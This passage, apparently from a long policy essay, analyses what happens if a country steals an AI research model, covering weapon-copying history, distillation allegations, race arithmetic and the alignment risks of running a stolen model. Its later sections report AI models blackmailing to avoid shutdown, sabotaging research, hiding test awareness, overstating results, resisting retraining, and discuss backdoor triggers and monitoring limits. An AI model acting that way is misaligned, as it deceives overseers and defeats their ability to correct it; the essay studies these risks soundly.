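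To copy such a weapon, a country needs laboratories, factories and skilled people who can use foreign knowledge. It also needs the knowledge, much of which is unwritten. Even the original maker can lose that knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records of the process survived and almost everyone who knew it had left.

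Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers, one of which is Germany before the First World War. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still caught up within three to five years, partly by using its excellent steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets.

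China had most of the advantages that should have made copying easier, including more money, more access to foreign companies and a vast cyber-espionage programme. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged its stealth fighter still inferior to the American F-22 about 20 years after China began work on it. Two cases cannot isolate the effect of complexity, because ships and planes differ in many other ways.

*International Security*, which published the article, later printed replies by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, with an answer from Gilli and Gilli (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*). Horowitz had warned in earlier work that military technology might become easier to copy as it drew more on commercial technology. His warning is relevant to AI because companies develop it with chips and software that they also use for ordinary business.

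The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts that Soviet theft often failed for the reasons Gilli and Gilli give, but argues that China is in a better position. Its factories supply the world's technology companies, and its universities and students contribute to global research. China can therefore learn openly from foreign experts, which Soviet engineers could rarely do.

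China has since made progress with jet engines, long one of its weak points. A GE Aerospace executive told FlightGlobal that Chinese engines were "catching up" but remained less capable than Western ones. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* describes Chinese aerospace innovation as accelerating. Slow copying can therefore still lead to real ability if the imitator keeps investing and the leader does not move too far ahead.

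Many of the difficulties in copying weapons come from manufacturing, which a thief who steals model weights largely avoids. But a thief that wanted to build a better model than the one it stole would be like a country that received finished F-22s and then had to design the next fighter.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

The closest present-day case is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using resellers to hide where the requests came from.

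The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and say it makes development cheaper and much faster. They argue, for instance, that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data the company took.

The agencies' evidence shows extensive copying more clearly than it shows how much the copying contributed. They infer its importance mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and do not estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of the advisory's dates are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. They could have helped with later versions of V3, but not with the original R1, which came out that January.

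Ten billion tokens would also be a small amount of text for AI training, less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in V3's main training. But a small amount of excellent material can matter a great deal, as the Stasi's best items did. Detailed solutions to hard problems, for example, can teach a model reasoning that it could not learn from ordinary web pages.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek had denied a similar charge in 2025. It told reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though its web data might have contained some AI-written text.

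China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Chen and Li (2026) reported the commerce ministry's response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

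Chinese companies have also developed new techniques themselves. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning that needs less memory because it omits one of the neural networks used in the standard method. Laboratories in several countries now use it. In May 2024 DeepSeek described a way to compress a model's working memory, which it said had cut memory use by about 93 percent compared with its previous model. DeepSeek published both techniques before the campaigns that the agencies describe. It also had no American original to copy when it later worked on running its V4 model on Huawei's chips.

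It is still unclear whether this is compounding or dependence. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from the much newer Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Going back to the leader for each new generation resembles the Soviet bloc's move from copying the System/360 to copying the System/370. But the Soviet bloc's computers fell further behind, while the best Chinese open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best public closed ones. Chinese companies also have strong designers and keep publishing original methods, much like the Soviet physicists who went on to design original bombs.

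US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models. That is reasonable to expect of a company that only distils, because it has to wait for a better model to copy. But a company that uses distillation to catch up and adds its own methods might get ahead.

The clearest test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation would be to cut off the supply of distilled data. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, which would make the data less useful. If Chinese models kept pace for a year after such measures took effect, distillation could not have been the main source of their progress. If they fell behind, that would suggest they had depended on it, though tighter limits on their access to American chips could also be the cause.

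The advisory also alleges that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse code for its own software. This comes closer to the theft of a research model, because an American model would have been doing some of the imitator's engineering as well as supplying it with training data. Anthropic could end that access by closing the accounts, but it could not cut off a thief who had a copy of the weights.

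### The first stolen object that could do research

None of the technologies that earlier imitators copied could help design their successors. Tupolev's engineers could learn from a B-29 how Boeing had solved certain problems, but they had to solve the next ones themselves. East Germany still needed researchers to read the documents the Stasi stole, test ideas and work out why a process failed. When the country's own research shrank, the stolen material could not replace it.

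Machine tools are the closest comparison to AI that can automate AI research, because they can make parts for other machines, including better machine tools. Soviet spies obtained information about how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Gilli and Gilli note that Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that were precise enough. Because these machines could make many propellers, they were more valuable than any single stolen part, just as Lowell's workshop was more valuable than a single loom. In both cases, people still had to decide what to make and design it.

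A research model could take over some of that work. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but could not replace them. Current models still need skilled researchers to direct them, so anyone who stole one today would be much like Tupolev, with an excellent example and some new tools but a lot left to work out. Most of the earlier imitators succeeded or failed depending on whether they had enough good designers of their own, and a model that fully automated AI research would remove that requirement.

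Other differences would work against the thief. Germany had several years to copy the *Dreadnought* before Britain's lead grew much, and the Soviet atomic bomb stayed useful for years even though the United States had better ones. AI models become outdated within months. A copied bomb could also deter attack, its main purpose, without being the best, whereas a stolen research model loses its value once the thief has another that is just as good.

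East Germany's experience also suggests a risk for a thief that relies too heavily on its copy. If a laboratory let the stolen model do most of its research and stopped training young researchers, it would soon have fewer people able to check the model's work. That might not matter if the model could build a better successor by itself. Otherwise, the laboratory would need to steal again and would have fewer people able to use what it stole.

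## Whether a thief could overtake the developer

When a thief copies a research model, its best model becomes as good as the developer's. But the developer still has the model, so the thief needs some other advantage to get ahead. It might have more computing power, use more of it for research, take fewer precautions, or have good ideas that the developer lacks. The developer might also slow down. On current figures, a long pause by the developer is the most likely way for a thief to get ahead, because no thief has enough chips to overtake the developer in the next year or two unless the developer slows down.

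### A year after the theft

Suppose the thief needs three months to get the stolen model running. The developer progresses at three times the ordinary pace throughout, while the thief, who has fewer chips, progresses at only 1.2 times the ordinary pace once the model works. After 12 months, the developer has made 36 months of ordinary progress. The thief has used the model for nine months and made 10.8 months of ordinary progress, so the developer leads by 25.2 months.

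The developer might pause from month 3 to month 9, for example to work on safety. It has made nine months of progress before the pause, and the thief makes 7.2 months of progress during it, so the developer still leads by 1.8 months when it resumes. If the thief also moved at three times the ordinary pace, it would catch up at month 6 and lead by nine months of progress at month 9.

The table shows the developer's lead in each case, in months of ordinary progress.

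| Case | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief at 1.2, no pause | 9 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Thief at 1.2, developer pauses from month 3 to month 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Thief at 3, no pause | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Thief at 3, developer pauses from month 3 to month 9 | 9 | −9 | −9 |

The example leaves a lot out. It assumes that the thief gets the developer's know-how along with the model, which overstates the thief's chances, and that the thief makes no progress while deploying the model, which understates them. Both sides progress at a constant pace, although a strong feedback loop would speed them up. The developer does nothing during the pause that would help its capabilities, and a single number represents everything that makes one AI programme better than another.

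### What could put the thief ahead

Without a pause, a thief that lost three months to deployment would have to move at four times the ordinary pace to catch up within a year. If pace grows with the square root of research computing power, as in the earlier growth equation when λ is 0.5, the thief would need about 1.8 times as many research chips as the developer. The slow thief in the example, which moves at 40 percent of the developer's pace, would have about 16 percent as many.

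The thief could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it had used only a fifth of its chips for research and moved all the rest, its pace would rise from 1.2 to about 2.7 by the same rule, nearly the developer's pace. This would be a drastic change for Chinese companies, which, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, are competing on other kinds of progress as well as at the frontier, partly because Beijing wants them to.

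Skipping safety work would help a thief only a little against a developer with far more computing power. Anthropic notes that only three of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, so a Chinese thief might well be less careful. But a developer that spends a third of its research computing power on safety moves only about 18 percent slower than it could, which is a small handicap against a thief with a sixth as many chips. Caution would decide the race only if the two sides had similar computing power, or if the developer stopped for months out of caution.

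A thief might also benefit from combining good ideas of its own with the developer's model. To be level after a year, the slow thief would need ideas worth 25 months of ordinary progress, and the fast one would need nine months' worth. Either thief would also have to keep its ideas secret. *Why America Wins*, a defence of the *AI 2027* forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, argues that methods leak constantly in both directions through published papers, recruitment and spying, so neither country is likely to get far ahead on algorithms alone.

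### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes one such theft month by month. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind the leading American developer. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research and to gather chips at a huge new data centre beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the American developer's algorithmic research.

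The American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August the Chinese project has deployed the stolen model and trained it further. The project is only two months behind the developer, though it still works at half the developer's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

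The thief has closed most of the gap despite progressing more slowly, because the scenario measures the gap in calendar time and the developer is accelerating. The developer's progress multiplier rises from 3 in February to 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises steadily between those dates, the developer makes about 60 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in the six months after the theft, and more than half of that in the last two.

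A thief that made half as much progress would have made 30 months of ordinary progress, a point the developer passed only about a month and a half earlier. Time lost to deployment could account for the rest of the two-month lag. In mid-2026, China was six months behind, which at the developer's pace came to about nine months of ordinary progress. By this reckoning, the theft leaves China closer in time but more than three times as far behind in algorithms. If the developer stopped work in August, the Chinese project, with its multiplier of 10, would need about three months to catch up.

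The near-tie also depends on how chips are distributed in the scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. It expected the American chips to remain divided among companies, leaving the leading company with 15 to 20 percent of the world total. In the scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world total into one project. The United States' fivefold advantage over China therefore shrinks to at most a twofold advantage between the two projects.

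DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's computing power at the time. Under the square-root rule, a thief with 1 percent would move at about 22 percent of the pace of a developer with 20 percent, while a thief with 10 percent would move at about 71 percent of that pace. The paper describes its assumptions about Chinese centralisation as conservative, meaning generous to China.

In the scenario, China keeps spying after the theft and learns how Agent-3 works and what the developer plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch its last spy. A thief with only Agent-2's weights would probably have been further behind by August.

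Having more or better researchers would do little to help a thief overtake the developer, because experiments also need chips. By one calculation, even 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, would speed up progress only 25-fold. China's larger supply of science graduates would therefore give it little advantage.

### How the forecast has changed

The AI 2027 team has since moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported an update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's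 median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

An August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also checked the predictions about China. According to the update, a 12 percent share of computing power still seemed reasonable and the six-month gap seemed roughly right, although an index of benchmarks put the gap at about four months. But the update reported no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring chips for them, so one of the main assumptions behind the near-tie had not come true on schedule.

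METR then published a report on Anthropic, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the weights.

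Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. These dates will probably change again. They matter here because China's chances of outbuilding the United States depend heavily on when the race takes place.

### Whether China could outbuild the United States

*Situational Awareness* and AI Frontiers argue that China's ability to build at a huge scale could give a thief the advantage. *Situational Awareness* gives the example of a 100-gigawatt cluster of AI chips.

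China has enough electricity to run its AI chips. Of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP thinks China can use, about 3.6 million are in the country. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about five gigawatts. The wind and solar capacity China added in 2025 alone would supply about 70 gigawatts, even if it averaged only a sixth of its rated output.

But a 100-gigawatt cluster would also need about 71 million H100s, more than 15 times as many as China can use today, including rented chips. IFP expected China's total to nearly double in 2027. If it kept doubling every year, China would have enough chips for such a cluster in about 2030, but it would have to put all of them into one project. The new American rule on rented chips makes that growth less likely.

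China's domestic chip production won't make up its shortfall in computing power soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from about 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, also cites an estimate that such controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

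Any advantage China has in construction doesn't yet show in its data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one. Building halls and power lines quickly is also of limited use if China cannot fill the halls with chips.

For comparison, the American company OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI notes that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean multiplying capacity by 2.5 each year. At that rate, OpenAI would have nearly five gigawatts at the end of 2026, enough to run about 3.4 million H100s, and could run 8.6 million a year later.

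If the Chinese government took over every AI chip in China now, it could give a thief roughly as much computing power as OpenAI has. By the end of 2027, OpenAI might have about as much as all of China, including whatever China could still rent. OpenAI would use much of that to serve customers, and it might build less than it plans. But its newer chips do more work per kilowatt than H100s, which would shift the comparison in OpenAI's favor.

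Ahmed (2026) reported in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag of Chinese models to as much as nine months.

The claim that China could outbuild the United States is much stronger for the 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if American controls stay as leaky as they are now, or by the late 2030s if the United States tightens them and extends them to chipmaking equipment. Once chips are plentiful, China's cheap electricity and fast construction would matter a great deal. A thief that stole a research model in 2027 would not have these advantages in time to win a race that was over by 2029, but it might if AI progress turns out slower, as the AI Futures Project expected a year ago.

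### How the developer might respond

Tighter security makes theft less likely but slows the developer's own researchers. *Situational Awareness* argues that the country should gladly accept a 10 percent slowdown in exchange for keeping its secrets, even though each company has a commercial reason to refuse. To check this with the race example, suppose that without the stolen model, the rival is six months behind and moves at the ordinary pace. A year later the developer leads by 30 months, or by 26.4 if security slows it by 10 percent.

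Security measures therefore shorten the developer's lead by 3.6 months. A theft by the slow thief would shorten it by 4.8 months, and a theft by the fast thief by 21 months. If the measures were certain to work, they would be worth the slowdown against the slow thief only if the chance of theft without them was at least 75 percent. Against the fast thief, a 17 percent chance would be enough. The slowdown is therefore much easier to justify when the likely thief has a lot of chips.

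After a theft, the developer's government might try sabotage. For each month that sabotage keeps the stolen model from working, the slow thief loses 1.2 months of progress and the fast thief loses three. But the thief can retaliate. If each side shut down the other's data centres for a month, the developer would lose three months of progress and the slow thief only 1.2. Sabotage helps the developer only if its own data centres are better protected, but in *AI 2027* the Chinese project, not the American one, has cut itself off from outside networks. American officials in the scenario also ask for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. Bombing them would risk a war between nuclear powers.

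The developer could instead work faster. In the scenario, the White House considers using emergency powers to give the developer other American companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. By the square-root rule, its research would go about 58 percent faster. But people would have less time to check each new model. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

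Negotiation is the remaining option, and people disagree about whether a large lead helps. Anthropic thinks the United States can engage China on safety most productively when it is well ahead. In *AI 2027*, China is interested in an arms-control treaty because it fears losing, but American officials expect to win and do not pursue its overtures. A lead strengthens a country's bargaining position but also gives it less reason to negotiate. By shrinking the lead, a theft might make the developer's government more willing to make a deal, though it would also destroy a lot of trust.

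The two governments have at least begun to discuss the subject. According to jacquesthibs, President Trump said on 20 November that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of their meeting contains little more detail. Four days before the meeting was announced, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

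*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, recommends a more ambitious agreement but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side also accepts that the other could destroy its computing power. Publishing the research would leave much less to steal.

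### What a theft does to a planned slowdown

Whether to slow down has become a practical question for American developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of recent progress as one reason. In November, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

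A developer that is ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. A theft shortens the time it can stop, because it removes the lead the developer had on the day of the theft and makes the rival faster during the pause. The table uses the figures from the race example to show how long the developer could stop before the rival caught up.

| Rival or thief | Pause starts at month 3 | Pause starts at month 6 |
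|---|---|---|
| No theft: rival six months behind, at the ordinary pace | 12 months | 18 months |
| Theft, thief at 1.2 | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| Theft, thief at 2 | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| Theft, thief at 3 | 3 months | 3 months |

If the thief progresses more slowly than the developer, the developer can pause for longer without being overtaken by first building up a lead. If the thief is equally fast, delaying the pause doesn't allow a longer one, and the developer can stop only for as long as the thief took to get the model running.

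The developer would also have to guess which row applied. It might know how many chips the thief had, but not how many the thief had moved to research or how well the model was working. If it had to be sure of staying ahead, it would plan for the fastest thief it thought plausible and stop for only three months, even if 7.5 months would have been safe.

An undetected theft would be worse. If a developer believed it had a one-year lead and paused for the whole year, it would resume work 27 months of ordinary progress behind a thief that advanced as fast as the developer could.

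Even then, the developer might have time for short delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. In the example, the developer could wait that long once without being overtaken by the fastest thief in the table, but could not do so again soon afterwards.

A developer could not sustain a longer slowdown after a theft. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants developers to pause as soon as possible and their government to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. A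 theft of the research model would leave them much less room to go slowly, because the pace they would need depends on how fast China is moving.

A theft also affects whether a rival slows down when the developer pauses. A company that keeps up by distilling the developer's models has nothing new to copy during a pause, so the pause slows it too. A stolen research model would let the company keep making progress on its own, and the better the model is at research, the less the company would depend on the developer's progress.

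Fear of a close rival can keep a developer from slowing down even when it has strong reasons to. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers find signs in autumn 2027 that the developer's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Some of them want to stop using it, but executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind.

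## Alignment risks of running a stolen research model

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. A stolen research model is at first as well aligned as the original, because its weights contain the results of its training. But the thief does not get the staff, monitoring systems and test records that help the developer catch flaws left by training. The thief may also retrain the model hastily and use it to build a successor, which could have flaws that neither the thief nor the developer has seen before.

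### What comes with the weights

| What the developer has | What the thief gets |
|---|---|
| Trained habits, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests | The same habits, until retraining changes them |
| Trained flaws, such as overstating results | The same flaws |
| Systems that monitor the model's work | Nothing |
| Limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Nothing |
| Staff who know how the model tends to fail | Nothing, unless it recruits them |
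| Records of tests and past incidents | Nothing, unless it steals those too |

A thief can build its own monitoring, but monitoring is becoming harder even for developers. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic worries about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the thinking in capable models never appears in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

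*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model. In 29 percent of transcripts, the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised it was being tested, but its text mentioned this in only about 1 percent. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. A thief who read only the model's text would have missed most cases of this recognition. Anthropic published these figures, but a thief who stole an unreleased model might have no such report.

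A model's good behaviour can also depend on its setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough for chatbots, but when Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. A thief who connects a stolen model to unfamiliar tools changes its setting in a similar way.

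The model's name can also affect its behavior. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A thief that wanted to hide its model's origin would probably rename it.

### Retraining can change more than the thief intends

The thief might want to retrain the model to remove refusals, teach it to use the thief's own tools, or make it follow the political line of the thief's government. Such retraining is usually fine-tuning, which means further training on a fairly small set of examples.

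Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. After training on 6,000 such examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material.

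Training a stolen model to carry out cyberattacks might therefore also make it deceive the thief. The comparison with teaching material suggests that the apparent purpose of the training examples matters, so some retraining for dangerous work may not have this effect.

Later researchers found the effect in many kinds of model, even when they changed the weights only slightly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations. Fine-tuning might strengthen a villainous character the model can already play. The model might infer a bad intention from the examples. Or the training process itself might cause the effect. Nobody has established which explanation is correct, so a thief could not reliably predict which kinds of retraining were safe.

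The result of retraining a stolen model also depends on earlier training that the thief never saw. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. A thief that tested its retraining on an open-weight model could therefore get a different result on the stolen one.

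### Whether good behaviour would last

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that some kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations much better than others. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, which reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples.

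The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the AI only advised people who faced dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as the larger set while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had raised the test score without making the model behave much better elsewhere. A thief that knew only the test scores could not tell which kind of training its model had received.

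Some of the good effects also survived later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But a thief would probably reward success at research, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

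OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

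These results make it risky to assume that a stolen model will keep its good behaviour through heavy retraining. Assuming the model will lose that behaviour is also risky, because OpenAI's bad documents had no lasting effect either.

### How flaws reach the next model

If an ordinary stolen model writes faulty code, the thief can fix the code and stop using the model. A research model also helps to train its successor, so its flaws can persist in the successor's weights after the thief retires the original.

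Clymer and colleagues describe three ways in which a misaligned model could deliberately sabotage AI development. It could put harmful goals or knowledge into the training data it writes, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when it judges other models. A careless or biased model could do similar damage without intending to.

Overstated results are a likely example. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports convinced AI reviewers that the agents had succeeded when they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. If a reviewer like this graded the practice problems used to train a new model, it would reward convincing but false reports along with good work, and the new model would learn to write such reports.

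A model can alter training data without being asked, as a small case from December shows. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would teach another model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Opus added a clause that let a model decline to carry out "with its own hands" a change it found abhorrent. The other model kept refusing objectionable retraining however many of the documents it was trained on, although the same method worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal, and the clause may not have been the only cause. But Lundqvist noticed the problem only because the experiment tested for the exact behaviour the clause affected.

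Flaws might also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, have it write lists of numbers, and train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits. If this happened with dangerous traits, people could read all the training data and find nothing wrong.

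*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. One model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time before training, and up to 50.4 percent of the time after training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. The figure was only about 13 percent when the researchers removed the standard instructions that had preceded each training example. The effect depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A thief that fully trained a successor model would therefore have more reason to worry about flaws that were visible in the data but that nobody had time to look for than about traits passed on subliminally.

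The risk of missing a serious flaw accumulates with each new generation of models. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of missing a serious new flaw each time it builds a model, and a hurried thief has a 20 percent chance. Over five generations, the chance of missing at least one is about 23 percent for the developer and 67 percent for the thief. These figures are invented, and a later check might catch an earlier mistake. A fast research programme accumulates the risk sooner because it goes through generations in less time.

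### Too much work for people to check

Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, so the AI researchers would write roughly 10,000 times as much as they could read.

A thief would probably have fewer people to read the model's output than the developer has, because it would tell few people about the theft. At 50 tokens a second, the 400,000 copies that might fit in Huawei's data centre at Horinger would write about 1.3 trillion words a day. If the thief trusted 100 people with the secret and they did nothing but read, they would see about one word in 150,000.

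People could have an AI summarise the work instead of reading all of it, but they would then depend on that AI, and the most capable one available to the thief is the stolen model itself. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of results turn out to be correct. Secrecy makes this worse, because the thief cannot easily ask outside experts to examine the model.

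### Why safety research may fall behind

A thief could use the stolen model to work on these alignment problems. Lermen argues that automation will help capability research more than alignment research, because capability results are easier to score. A program either passes its tests or fails, so an AI can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. On one widely used programming test, the best published score rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model would seek power or hide its intentions, and they still disagree about what an aligned model should do when it gets conflicting instructions from the people it answers to.

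The best evidence against Lermen comes from problems that researchers can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents devised training methods and tested each on a small model for about 30 minutes, using a single chip. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

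A thief with few safety experts could therefore use a stolen model to repair many known faults cheaply. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because good benchmarks already existed, and they distinguish such failures from harder problems where people cannot easily judge the answer. Determining whether the stolen model is hiding something from the thief is one of those harder problems.

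### Why a thief might distrust the model

The developer might have prepared for a theft by training the model to respond to a secret phrase that would identify a stolen copy, as Banerjee suggested. It could also have trained the model to work badly or stop helping if the model found good evidence that it had been stolen. Lohn's testimony suggests that the Chinese government already worries about hidden triggers in foreign models. A thief could worry about these measures even if the developer had taken none of them.

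Nief and colleagues show that a test can miss trained behaviour. One of their wolf-loving students learned from examples that began by telling it that it was ChatGPT. When questions began the same way, it named the wolf 97.9 percent of the time. When they told it that it was Qwen, its real name, it did so 0.9 percent of the time. A tester who used only its real name would have concluded that it disliked wolves.

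A thief has one advantage over an ordinary customer, because it can examine the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into readable text. AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. But the tool's training does not directly reward accurate explanations, and failing to find a problem does not prove that the model has none.

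Distrust of the model would slow the thief down. A two-month inspection would use up most of the value of a model with a three-month lead. The thief might keep the model away from the thief's most important code, or have people approve everything it did. Barring it from writing training data or grading other models would be the most cautious choice, but would give up much of what makes a research model worth stealing. Retraining the model to remove suspected tricks could also damage its good behaviour.

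Some of this delay is good for safety. A thief that suspects sabotage has a reason to build the monitoring and limits that did not come with the weights, and these would also help against unintentional flaws.

### Would the thief really be more dangerous?

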